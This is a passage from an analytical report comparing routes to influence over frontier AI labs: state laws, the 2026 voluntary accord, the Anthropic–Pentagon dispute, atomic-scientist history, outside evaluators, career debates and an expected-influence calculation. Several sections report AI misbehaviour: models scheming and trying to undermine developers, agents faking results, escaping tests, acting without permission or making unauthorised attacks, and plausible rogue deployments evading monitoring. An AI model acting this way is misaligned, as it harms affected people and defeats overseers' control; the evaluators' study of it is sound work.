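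An adviser's influence also depends on keeping one person's trust. Sacks left the post in March 2026, about 14 months after he started, to co-chair the president's council of science advisers. Dozens of officials had worked on Biden's AI order, but it lasted only slightly longer than Sacks's time in the post.

### The voluntary accord of September 2026

The safety agreement that Trump and the labs signed in September 2026 took much less time than a law. They signed it about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, whereas California took 19 months to get from Wiener's first bill to a signed law. A president can bring the heads of rival companies together, and they have good reasons to attend because his government buys their products and can investigate them.

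The companies can also abandon the agreement without breaking any law. Trump called it "morally binding", a term that doesn't imply fines, court orders or any power to stop a release. A White House official cited the agreement to Curi as evidence that OpenAI had been a good partner, so the companies gained some political goodwill just by signing.

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, including promises to test models before release and protect them from theft. Those promises may have improved testing, but they didn't prevent the incidents of 2026. The new accord could do more than those earlier promises if legislators turn its terms into law, as California did with the labs' own safety plans.

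### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government was much harsher with Anthropic. In 2025 the company won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, on terms that barred the military from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded the right to use the AI for any lawful purpose. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct private industry.

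Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he was declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government was probably punishing the company for its public criticism. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

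The government could stop buying from Anthropic, scare off some of its other customers and give the work to a competitor. But it didn't get Anthropic to drop the two limits by the deadline, and it never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and Anthropic could manage without the contract, whose whole value was little more than two days of the company's revenue by mid-2026. The label was a greater danger to Anthropic because it could have driven away companies that work for the military, but Anthropic's sales kept growing very fast.

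A smaller lab that relied on military contracts might have given in. Hegseth was also using powers Congress had granted for other purposes, and a new law could give a future defence secretary a much stronger position. Even then, officials would have to deal with the researchers who complicated Anthropic's later talks with the Pentagon.

As with Google and Project Maven, refusing mostly changed which company did the work. But this dispute also brought the limits on military AI into public debate, and OpenAI felt it had to say that it had such limits.

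### How public office and political money compare

Few people hold posts like these. California and New York have 333 state legislators, and only a handful have led the drafting of a law for frontier labs. Still, someone running for an open seat against four equally strong candidates has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is far better than any plausible chance of becoming a lab's chief executive. Members of Congress must be US citizens, which rules out many of the labs' foreign researchers. There are many more jobs for aides, who write bills and advise the people voting on them.

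Many of these posts require no technical skill. Wiener and Sacks trained as lawyers, and Hegseth had been a television presenter and an army officer. Bores's technical background helped him understand what he was regulating, but he still had to win votes and negotiate with a governor. For someone who is good with people and mediocre at machine learning, politics is a much more promising route than research.

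A state law is unusually influential because it binds every lab under it, including those whose leaders would never have listened to its author. An employee who persuades Anthropic to publish its risk assessments has changed only one company, and the others may gain by not following. SB 53 applies to all five leading labs, but it requires little of them.

How quickly someone can influence policy depends on their role. Bores's law takes effect in January 2027, four years after he took office. A newcomer who wins a seat in November 2028 and works at the same pace would have a law in force in January 2033, possibly after the most important decisions about AGI have been made. An aide or adviser can start within months of an election, and a donor can act immediately, but the politicians they help still need time to pass laws.

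Statutes also last longer than most other forms of influence. SB 53 will remain in force after Wiener leaves for Washington, unless California repeals it, Congress overrides it, or a court blocks it. The next president may undo a presidential adviser's work, and a donor has to give again at the next election.

So far, political donors and officials have had more effect on how fast labs must move, or how much they must disclose, than on what labs build. The Pentagon dispute was about direction, since it concerned what an AI may do in a war. The two original state bills were also about direction, because they would have let a state keep a dangerous model off the market. Both provisions passed the legislature, but the governor kept each from becoming law.

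## Case reports: scientists and critics working from outside

Scientists and critics outside the labs can't pass a law or stop a release, so they have to persuade somebody who can. The physicists who proposed the atomic bomb, built it and then tried to restrain its use had the same problem. Between 1939 and 1954 they tried letters, reports, a petition, resignation, lobbying and advisory posts, which makes them the closest historical comparison.

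### How the atomic scientists fared

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian refugee living in New York, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He drafted a warning to President Roosevelt and asked Albert Einstein to sign it, since Roosevelt was far more likely to read a letter from Einstein. That October, Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, but its first budget was only $6,000, and the full bomb programme did not begin until about two years later.

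A calculation by two other refugees probably did more to start the bomb project. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, at the University of Birmingham, worked out that a small sphere of pure uranium-235 could explode with the force of thousands of tons of TNT. Most physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium. A British committee checked the idea, and its 1941 report helped persuade Roosevelt to approve a full-scale effort.

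Scientists who asked for restraint had much less success. By 1945 Szilárd was working for the Manhattan Project in Chicago, but he was far from the people deciding how to use the bomb. In June a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb somewhere uninhabited. It correctly predicted an arms race, reasoning that other countries would soon learn to build their own bombs. The war secretary's advisers had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Four senior physicists they consulted, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and the advisers kept to their recommendation.

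In July Szilárd and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman to state the terms of surrender, and give Japan a chance to accept them, before using atomic bombs. They sent it through the army's chain of command, and it never reached him. The government kept the petition secret for more than a decade, so it couldn't influence the public either.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. He is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. Security officials forbade him to tell his colleagues why, so in Hirschman's terms he had exit without voice, and the project carried on without him. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met privately. Supporters of the conferences credit them with helping to prepare the 1963 treaty that banned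 most nuclear tests. If so, Rotblat had some influence, but it came nearly 19 years after he left the project.

The scientists' clearest success came in 1946. The War Department had backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run atomic energy and threatened scientists with long prison sentences for breaking secrecy rules. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed a federation to oppose it. They lobbied Congress and taught legislators and reporters the basic physics. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and in August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge. The younger scientists won without the support of Oppenheimer, their most famous colleague, who had backed the War Department's bill.

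The scientists changed who controlled the bomb but had little effect on how many bombs the country built. The United States had about a dozen when the commission took over in 1947 and more than 1,000 by 1953. The act also kept strict secrecy.

Oppenheimer tried to influence policy as an adviser. In 1949 a committee he chaired advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered one. In 1952 another panel he chaired urged the government not to hold the bomb's first test, but it went ahead that autumn. In 1954 the commission, which was under the civilian control the scientists had campaigned for, ended his role as an adviser by voting 4–1 against restoring his security clearance.

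### Where the comparison breaks down

In 1945 one government owned the whole atomic bomb project, so the scientists knew whom they had to persuade. Critics of AI have to persuade five leading labs and several governments, and a lab that agrees with them may fall behind one that doesn't. But today's critics can publish what they think and try many of the models themselves, while Szilárd could have gone to prison for discussing the bomb in public.

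The 1946 campaign also had two advantages that AI critics lack. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas the worst AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins to computer systems. And there was hardly any private atomic industry to fund an opposing campaign, while AI executives and investors have funded Leading the Future.

The two early efforts that succeeded asked governments for a weapon those governments already had reason to want. Warnings about a dangerous technology can persuade people to build it first, which should still worry people who plan to warn the public about AI. Szilárd's warning had this effect, and so did the fear of DeepMind among OpenAI's founders.

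### Changing how a lab tests its models

Outside evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. One of the best-documented cases of a lab changing its plans in response concerns gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with open weights, meaning that anyone could download and retrain it. Before the release, OpenAI needed to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks, so it tried to do this itself and asked METR and other outsiders to criticise its method.

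METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's own figures, by category, add up to eight.

| Type of recommendation | Adopted | Made |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to show its full ability | 5 | 7 |
| Running additional tests | 2 | 6 |
| Explaining or publishing other information | 1 | 3 |
| Reducing the risk | 0 | 1 |

Some of the changes involved a test that could affect how dangerous OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be, because an earlier model had already beaten experts on the other three biology tests. The test asks a model to find errors in laboratory instructions. After METR asked for further checks on it, OpenAI corrected faults that had inflated the scores and ran all the models again. It also retrained gpt-oss on material more like the test, to see how much better a malicious user could make the model.

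OpenAI was less willing to say what result would have counted as too dangerous. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds but didn't share them.

None of this shows that METR changed the release. OpenAI hadn't asked METR whether releasing the weights was wise, and would consider only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the experiments, says the results contributed to the company's decision to release the model. METR therefore improved the evidence for a decision that OpenAI might well have made anyway.

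### Finding faults for the labs to fix

Government testers have also got labs to fix faults. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined OpenAI's products in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and the company fixed them within one business day. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports about weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse. In response, OpenAI changed its products, its enforcement and the software that detects misuse, and AISI concluded that the safeguards had become much stronger.

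These were real changes in how OpenAI protects its models, and outsiders caused them. But they took little effort from OpenAI, which had its own reasons to want secure products. An evaluator who reports a fault that can be fixed in a day is asking for much less than one who wants a model withdrawn.

This work doesn't require decades of experience. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Xander Davies, who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. At 25, he leads the team that tries to break through the labs' safeguards. He said the companies that receive his team's findings "try to fix it, report something back to us."

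### Releases that evaluators have not stopped

In 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), Apollo found more scheming and deception than in any other leading model it had encountered, and advised Anthropic not to release that version even inside the company.

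Anthropic released a later version that May. It's unclear whether Apollo stopped the release of the early one, because labs routinely replace early versions and Anthropic might never have released it anyway. Apollo's tests also used instructions that invited scheming. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Apollo's view that the model's attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed in practice.

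A contributor to the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* thought it strange that Anthropic hadn't hired Apollo again to test the final version. The same person thought far worse of companies that neither admit such risks nor try to reduce them. Anthropic got alarming headlines because it published Apollo's warning, and a lab that never hires an evaluator avoids that kind of embarrassment.

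OpenAI's delays in 2026 are also hard to credit to outsiders. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model while it strengthened safeguards. It cites its own evaluations and lessons from the Hugging Face incident, but no outside evaluator's advice. It also calls Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two organisations ran different tests, so both could be right, but customers relying on OpenAI alone would have had a less complete picture.

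News that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, came out on the same day as AISI's findings, though nothing public connects the two. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the decision as apparently unilateral and argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

### Research and ideas that labs adopted

METR may have had more influence through the idea behind responsible scaling policies than through any single test. It developed the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals and was still part of another nonprofit. Under such a policy, a lab decides in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, and tests its models for those abilities. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with inspiring it. By February 2025, METR could list such policies from eight companies, including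 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

This is the strongest case here of outside work changing what several labs do. Anthropic's acknowledgement means we don't have to rely on METR's word for its own influence, at least for the first policy. The later policies are harder to attribute to METR, because governments were also pressing companies to explain how they would manage serious risks. The labs also wrote the policies themselves and could choose lenient thresholds. But the idea no longer depended on any one lab's goodwill once California required the largest labs to publish such plans and follow them.

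Labs also adopt outside research that makes their work easier. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train a model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Meta used it to train its Llama 3 models the following year. An outside academic can therefore change how a large company builds AI. But the method works for whatever preferences the company chooses, so its inventors gained no say over what Meta's models would be like. The scaling policies matter more if influence is judged by its effect on the direction of AI development rather than the speed, though a useful training method probably spreads faster.

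### Forecasts and public argument

It is harder to find a decision that the AI Futures Project has changed. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Vice-President JD Vance said in an interview the next month that he had read it. But when asked about pausing AI, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and the administration went on to fight state AI laws. The group's estimate of how little Anthropic's training delay would achieve came out after the company had announced the delay, so it can't have influenced that decision.

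Forecasts could still affect later decisions by changing what officials and researchers expect. This influence is slow and leaves few records, so the group's effect is uncertain and may not be large.

A public demand is easier to judge because it is either met or not. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking every lab to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who set up his own AI company, xAI, the same month. No leading lab agreed to the pause.

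Other critics have gained influence by taking government jobs. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning about a race to build "God-like AI". Two months later, the British government made him chair of the taskforce that became AISI. The government had already announced the taskforce, so his essay probably affected who ran it more than whether it existed. Still, a critic who had never worked at a lab came to lead the body that would test the labs' models.

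Academics have influenced legislation too. After Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two other experts for advice. Their 2025 report recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers, and Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to reflect it. The experts had no vote, but Wiener had good reason to follow their advice because the governor who had blocked the first bill had asked for it.

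In September 2026 Bernie Sanders arranged for Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to brief senators of both parties privately for an hour, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and has since won a Nobel Prize. No federal law has followed the briefing. It gave the three access to senators and may help those senators recognise a good bill later, but it isn't yet evidence of influence.

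### Access by consent

An evaluator can examine an unreleased model only if the lab allows it. METR did its gpt-oss review under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with an unpublished draft, but it kept its conclusions. The removed passage concerned the danger thresholds, which METR was least satisfied with. AISI's work with the labs is also voluntary, and Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes that the institute's findings and guidance aren't binding.

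A lab can therefore refuse an evaluator who becomes too troublesome, much as the commission refused Oppenheimer. Evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with the labs, even if nobody threatens them. They also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and this may make other employees more cautious.

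Their access has nevertheless grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It thought they couldn't yet hide a large one from an active investigation. A METR researcher also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. Both tests found new weaknesses. These findings are valuable, but METR's summaries don't mention any release or training run that a company changed because of them.

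Another danger is that a lab will use an evaluator's name to reassure people. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited a company or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its access has improved since then, but it still can't order a lab to do anything.

Evaluators can also give labs good reasons to restrict access, and a lab that is reluctant to let outsiders in can now cite failures at AISI and METR. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents it was testing had acted without permission against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*). METR had two security incidents that year, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

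### Why governments listen to outsiders

Outsiders are easier to believe when they don't profit from the company they are judging. METR accepts no money from AI companies, although it uses a lot of free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, so someone who hopes to make enough money at Anthropic to fund independent testing would have to leave before METR could accept a donation. METR still raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026.

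This independence gives evaluators an audience that a lab's own safety team may not have. After METR investigated the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on 30 September about that incident and similar ones across the industry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had by then documented 44 cases in which AI agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data.

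Legislators could make such access compulsory. The EU's AI Act already lets the European AI Office demand access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. METR has a contract to advise the office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. If the office uses these powers, some outside evaluators will no longer need a lab's permission to test its models.

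## Advice from insiders and career advisers, and a worked comparison of the routes

Someone choosing between a lab, a government office and an independent evaluator can find plenty of advice, though much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. Lab employees own shares in their companies, campaigners want recruits, and career advisers depend on donors. Most write for people who want to reduce the risks of AI, so their advice suits them better than someone who wants power for its own sake.

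### Joining for the work rather than the influence

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours advises people who want to do good with their careers, and its view of lab jobs has become more cautious. In June 2023, it listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards among the advantages of working there. It warned that only very senior people would influence many specific decisions, but thought a good employee could become part of the lab's "conscience".

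The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), dates mostly from an August 2024 update. It no longer lists that advantage and says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours still favours jobs in safety research, information security and release policy, because lab staff have better models, more computing power and direct contact with the people who will use their results. It tells readers to avoid most other jobs, from training larger models to sales, unless they greatly trust the company's leaders.

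80,000 Hours is indirectly tied to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Amodei owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses this, and its advice has moved away from what one would expect from these ties.

In 2026, 80,000 Hours also began appealing to people who already work at a lab. Its *What should you do next?* tells them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". One of its three examples from OpenAI is employees' pressure on the company over its political activities. The other two are people who left, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, who is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. These are reasons to use a lab job well, or to leave it, more than to apply for one.

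*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* sets out what one researcher considered before joining a lab's safety team. An outsider's idea can affect a model only if somebody at the lab reads it, believes it and uses it, whereas an insider has a manager whose job includes persuading the relevant people that the work matters. This advantage is greater if AGI is near, because outside ideas take time to spread.

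The same researcher expected changing the organisation to be far harder than changing a single team's views. Many more people want to join these teams than the labs can hire, so a new recruit may add little. Promising ideas also tend to start outside the labs. For example, Redwood Research pioneered AI control before the labs took it up. AI control aims to get useful work safely out of an AI that may be working against its users. One reader replied that the main reason to work at a lab is money and status, and that people should recognise this.

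### Whether a newcomer can slow a lab down

Some opponents of lab work argue that nobody joining now will ever be able to slow a lab down. A newcomer would have to win an influential post without losing their own views, push the company against its commercial interests, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. If each of these four steps, counting keeping their views as one, had a 30% chance of success, the chance of managing all of them would be less than 1%. Many of the safety-minded people who tried this at OpenAI have left.

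The best counterexample is probably Greg Brockman's second donation. Lovely reports that employees forced him to abandon it. But it took many employees, and the dispute was about political money rather than the pace of research. Brookings' *Researchers united* takes a middle position. It argues that a few committed employees can influence how a company develops AI, but that leaders control the budgets and perhaps no single employee could stop a release.

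A better reply is that people can do useful work at a lab besides slowing it down. Somebody inside has to turn alignment research into safeguards that work on the lab's own models. Raising the chance that AGI goes well by a hundredth of a percentage point would be a remarkable achievement for one researcher's career. Opponents answer that the same person might make AGI arrive sooner, leaving everyone else less time to make it safe. The two sides disagree largely about whether the labs can solve alignment with something like today's methods. People who think this is impossible see little benefit in a lab job to make up for the lost time.

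A lab may also give up computing power more readily than time. Setting aside 5% of its computers for safety research slows its other work slightly, while a safety review that holds up a release delays everyone. Safety staff who ask for computers might therefore achieve more than those who ask for delays. But according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to the superalignment team, which reportedly never got access to it.

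### Whether a lab changes the people who join it

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks a lab changes its staff far more than they change it. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she argued to effective altruists, members of a movement to do as much good as possible, that one of them can't influence a company of 1,000 people that has duties to its investors and is racing its rivals. She had supported putting safety-minded people into OpenAI around 2016, when it was small enough for them to set its culture. She thinks that chance was gone by the time ChatGPT showed how valuable the product was.

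Elmore worries more about silence than about wasted effort. People at a lab may have signed confidentiality agreements, and their friends outside may keep quiet because they hope to work there one day or trust the people who do. She would rather they all spoke openly and helped build public pressure for regulation.

Several readers disagreed. One had not seen the corruption she described as inevitable, and thought that lab experience gave people more expertise and a better platform. This reader believed that a safety paper from Google DeepMind had much more effect on public debate than it would have had from an unknown group. The reader also thought the pressure to keep quiet was worse for people who wanted jobs in AI policy, in which case moving from a lab to a ministry wouldn't remove it.

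Another reader suspected that nearly everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. This is a good reason for a recruit to doubt their own confidence, but we can't tell from it how large the effect is.

Elmore accepted that almost nothing would change at the labs if all the effective altruists left. She meant that these employees weren't making the labs safer, though they might still be helping the labs make money. This weakens the claim that their departure would slow AI down, so her case depends mostly on how much more they could achieve outside.

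The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took these worries seriously but still joined Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains that he wanted to help design the character of the company's AI, Claude, which he thought suited his skills unusually well. He wasn't certain that Anthropic was good for the world, but he felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it. He also thought his own work could do good even if the company as a whole did not.

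He also took precautions. He had already published his main views on AI, so other people could tell if his views changed. He agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about anything except his work there, and said that if this arrangement broke down, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to resign or see his shares lose value. But he refused to promise that his views wouldn't move towards his colleagues', because his colleagues might be right. *The moral critic of the AI industry* records Elmore's one-word response, "Sellout".

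Nobody seems to have measured how much working at a lab changes people. Comparing new recruits with long-serving staff wouldn't show this, because the people who object most may leave. Those who remain would then look more contented even if none of them had changed their minds.

The public cases mostly count against Elmore. Jacob Coxon resigned after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and warned that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" (Chivers 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). The OpenAI employees whose donations Pho and Waldron traced had not adopted the company president's politics either. However, reporters are more likely to notice employees who break with their company than those who gradually stop worrying. A proper study would ask recruits about their views before they started and again every year, including after they left.

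Until someone does that study, a recruit can at least make it easier to notice a change and act on it. One of Elmore's readers suggested living well below a lab salary, keeping friends outside the company, and publicly naming the events that would make one leave. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice and adds that some companies have steered applicants for safety jobs towards other work. A recruit could agree with the lab on what their work will be before signing, while they still have bargaining power.

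### Whether safety jobs help the wrong side

Remmelt Ellen objects even to safety research at the labs. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), he argues that engineers make AI systems more complex faster than safety researchers can learn to contain them. He adds that methods for inspecting and aligning models also make the models easier to sell. He also says that managers can move safety staff to other projects, and that having a safety team helps a lab recruit idealists and reassure politicians.

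80,000 Hours concedes part of this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to control models and arguably sped up the field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall. Ellen's point about reassurance is most convincing when a safety team can't affect a release, and less convincing when testers find faults that lead a company to shelve a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

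Ellen also complained that the 80,000 Hours job board presented jobs such as IT support at AI labs as "handpicked" ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Benjamin Hilton replied for the organisation that even non-safety jobs at a lab could be the best step for some readers. The August 2024 update was much closer to Ellen's position on those jobs, though there is no evidence that Ellen caused the change.

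Another reader defended lab work with the familiar argument that if a safety-minded person refuses the job, someone less careful will take it. This reader thought beliefs inside an organisation tend to converge, so it helps to have people there who argue for caution. An engineer who raises safety concerns may also be harder to dismiss than a safety specialist, who is expected to raise them.

80,000 Hours doubts that the next candidate would do the job as well as the person hired, because the lab had some reason to choose that person. If a recruit is much better than the next candidate, their safety work makes more difference, but so does anything they do to speed up the lab. People who assume they are irreplaceable when assessing the good they do, but replaceable when assessing the harm, are biased in their own favour.

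### What surveys of opinion add

There doesn't seem to be a published survey of lab staff on where influence over AGI lies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. Many AI workers are employed outside frontier labs, and elite researchers at those labs can speak more freely. But the result fits the theory that people competing for promotion avoid open disagreement, and suggests most employees don't use the little influence they have.

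*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in mid-2024. When asked for their biggest worry about AI, only 3.9% of answers concerned the concentration of power. Most respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the question didn't cover who could do something about these worries. Still, most researchers don't seem to see their field mainly as a contest for control.

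In the *Survey of AI safety leaders*, 58 people attending a private meeting on existential risk in February 2026 chose up to three fields they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and pressure on companies came top. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. One respondent complained that most training fellowships in AI safety serve as internship programmes for the labs.

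They were choosing where extra effort would help most, so a low rank for technical research could mean enough people already do it. The ranking is still relevant to someone choosing a career, who would also be adding effort to what others already do. Critics in the comments pointed out that the organisers invited people who broadly share one outlook, and that some of the recommended reading argued for particular priorities.

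### A formula for expected influence

None of this tells a particular person how the routes compare. A rough calculation can help, because it shows which disagreements affect the choice:

expected influence = *p* × *w* × *s* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance of reaching a position, *w* is the position's weight in decisions, *s* is the share of the critical years that someone spends in it, and *d* is the chance that they still push in the direction they first intended. The critical years run from the start of 2027 until AGI arrives.

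The scale for weight is arbitrary, so suppose the head of a leading lab has 10,000 points. If Anthropic's 5,300 employees together could match their chief executive, the average employee would have about 2 points. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a "small cadre" of elite researchers with extraordinary influence, so an exceptional researcher gets 200. A senior executive just below the top gets 1,000.

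California's SB 53 binds all five leading labs but requires little of them. A legislator who leads on such a law gets 200 points for each lab, or 1,000 in total, and an aide or adviser who works on one gets 100. An outside evaluator with 100 staff and a total of 500 points would average 5 points per employee. An exceptional researcher there gets 100, half of what they would get inside a lab, because a lab can refuse to cooperate with an outside evaluator.

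The next table gives these weights, the years needed to start having an effect, and the chance of success for three people: a strong engineer whom a lab could replace, an exceptional researcher, and someone with political skill but no special technical ability.

| Position | Weight | Years needed | Engineer's chance | Researcher's chance | Politically skilled person's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
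| Lab job | 2 (researcher: 200) | 1 | 20% | 90% | 10% |
| Senior lab executive | 1,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Founder who heads a leading lab | 10,000 | 3 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Political aide or adviser on AI | 100 | 2 | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Legislator who leads on an AI law | 1,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Outside evaluator or critic | 5 (researcher: 100) | 1 | 20% | 90% | 20% |

Some evidence supports a few of these inputs. The politically skilled person's 2% is a one-in-five chance of winning an open seat multiplied by an assumed one-in-ten chance of then leading on an AI law. That person's six years allow for an election in November 2028 and a law that takes as long as Alex Bores's did. Jakub Pachocki took seven years to become OpenAI's chief scientist, so five years is optimistic. An aide needs perhaps a year to find the right post and another to affect a decision, since the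 voluntary accord of 2026 took about two months and California's law took 19. The other chances and delays are assumptions.

The value of *d* is also a guess. The calculation uses 50% for lab positions, which reflects Elmore's warning without assuming that nearly everyone changes. It uses 80% for the rest, because politicians and campaigners can lose sight of their aims too.

The median forecast for AGI in the *Survey of AI safety leaders* was 2033, which gives seven critical years. The survey defined AGI as able to do over 90% of jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, so AI that matches people only at intellectual work could come sooner. The main calculation also assumes that labs stop depending on their researchers at the end of 2030, so an exceptional researcher who joins a lab has leverage for three of the seven years. Their expected influence is 90% × 200 × 3/7 × 50%, or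 about 39 points.

| Position | Engineer | Exceptional researcher | Politically skilled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab job | 0.09 | 39 | 0.04 |
| Senior lab executive | 0.14 | 4.3 | 0.43 |
| Founder who heads a leading lab | 0.03 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| Political aide or adviser on AI | 1.1 | 5.7 | 11 |
| Legislator who leads on an AI law | 0.23 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| Outside evaluator or critic | 0.69 | 62 | 0.69 |

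The engineer does eight times better at an outside evaluator than in a lab, because the weight is 2.5 times greater, the influence lasts twice as long, and the chance of keeping to the original aim is 1.6 times higher. Becoming an aide looks better still, but the difference is too small to trust with inputs this rough.

People who seek promotion have the influence of their ordinary job while they wait, so it's fair to add the first two rows. The totals are 0.23 for the engineer and 43 for the researcher, and both would still do better outside the labs.

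### Changing the dates

*Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (2026) sets out three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argues that a new graduate and a senior official needn't plan for the same date because their leverage is so different. The next table compares the routes if AGI arrives at the end of 2029, 2033 or 2046.

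The comparison also varies the date when labs stop depending on researchers. According to SmarterX, a company that makes a podcast about AI, OpenAI has an internal target for AI to do a significant fraction of its research by 2028. The end of 2028 is an early estimate for when labs stop depending on researchers, because AI could do a significant fraction of the research without replacing them. In the most favourable case for lab staff, they keep their leverage until AGI arrives.

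| AGI arrives | Lab researchers lose leverage | Engineer: lab / outside | Researcher: lab / outside | Political skill: aide / legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | End of 2028 | 0.07 / 0.53 | 30 / 48 | 5.3 / 0 |
| End of 2029 | When AGI arrives | 0.13 / 0.53 | 60 / 48 | 5.3 / 0 |
| End of 2033 | End of 2028 | 0.03 / 0.69 | 13 / 62 | 11 / 2.3 |
| End of 2033 | End of 2030 | 0.09 / 0.69 | 39 / 62 | 11 / 2.3 |
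| End of 2033 | When AGI arrives | 0.17 / 0.69 | 77 / 62 | 11 / 2.3 |
| End of 2046 | End of 2040 | 0.13 / 0.76 | 59 / 68 | 14 / 11 |
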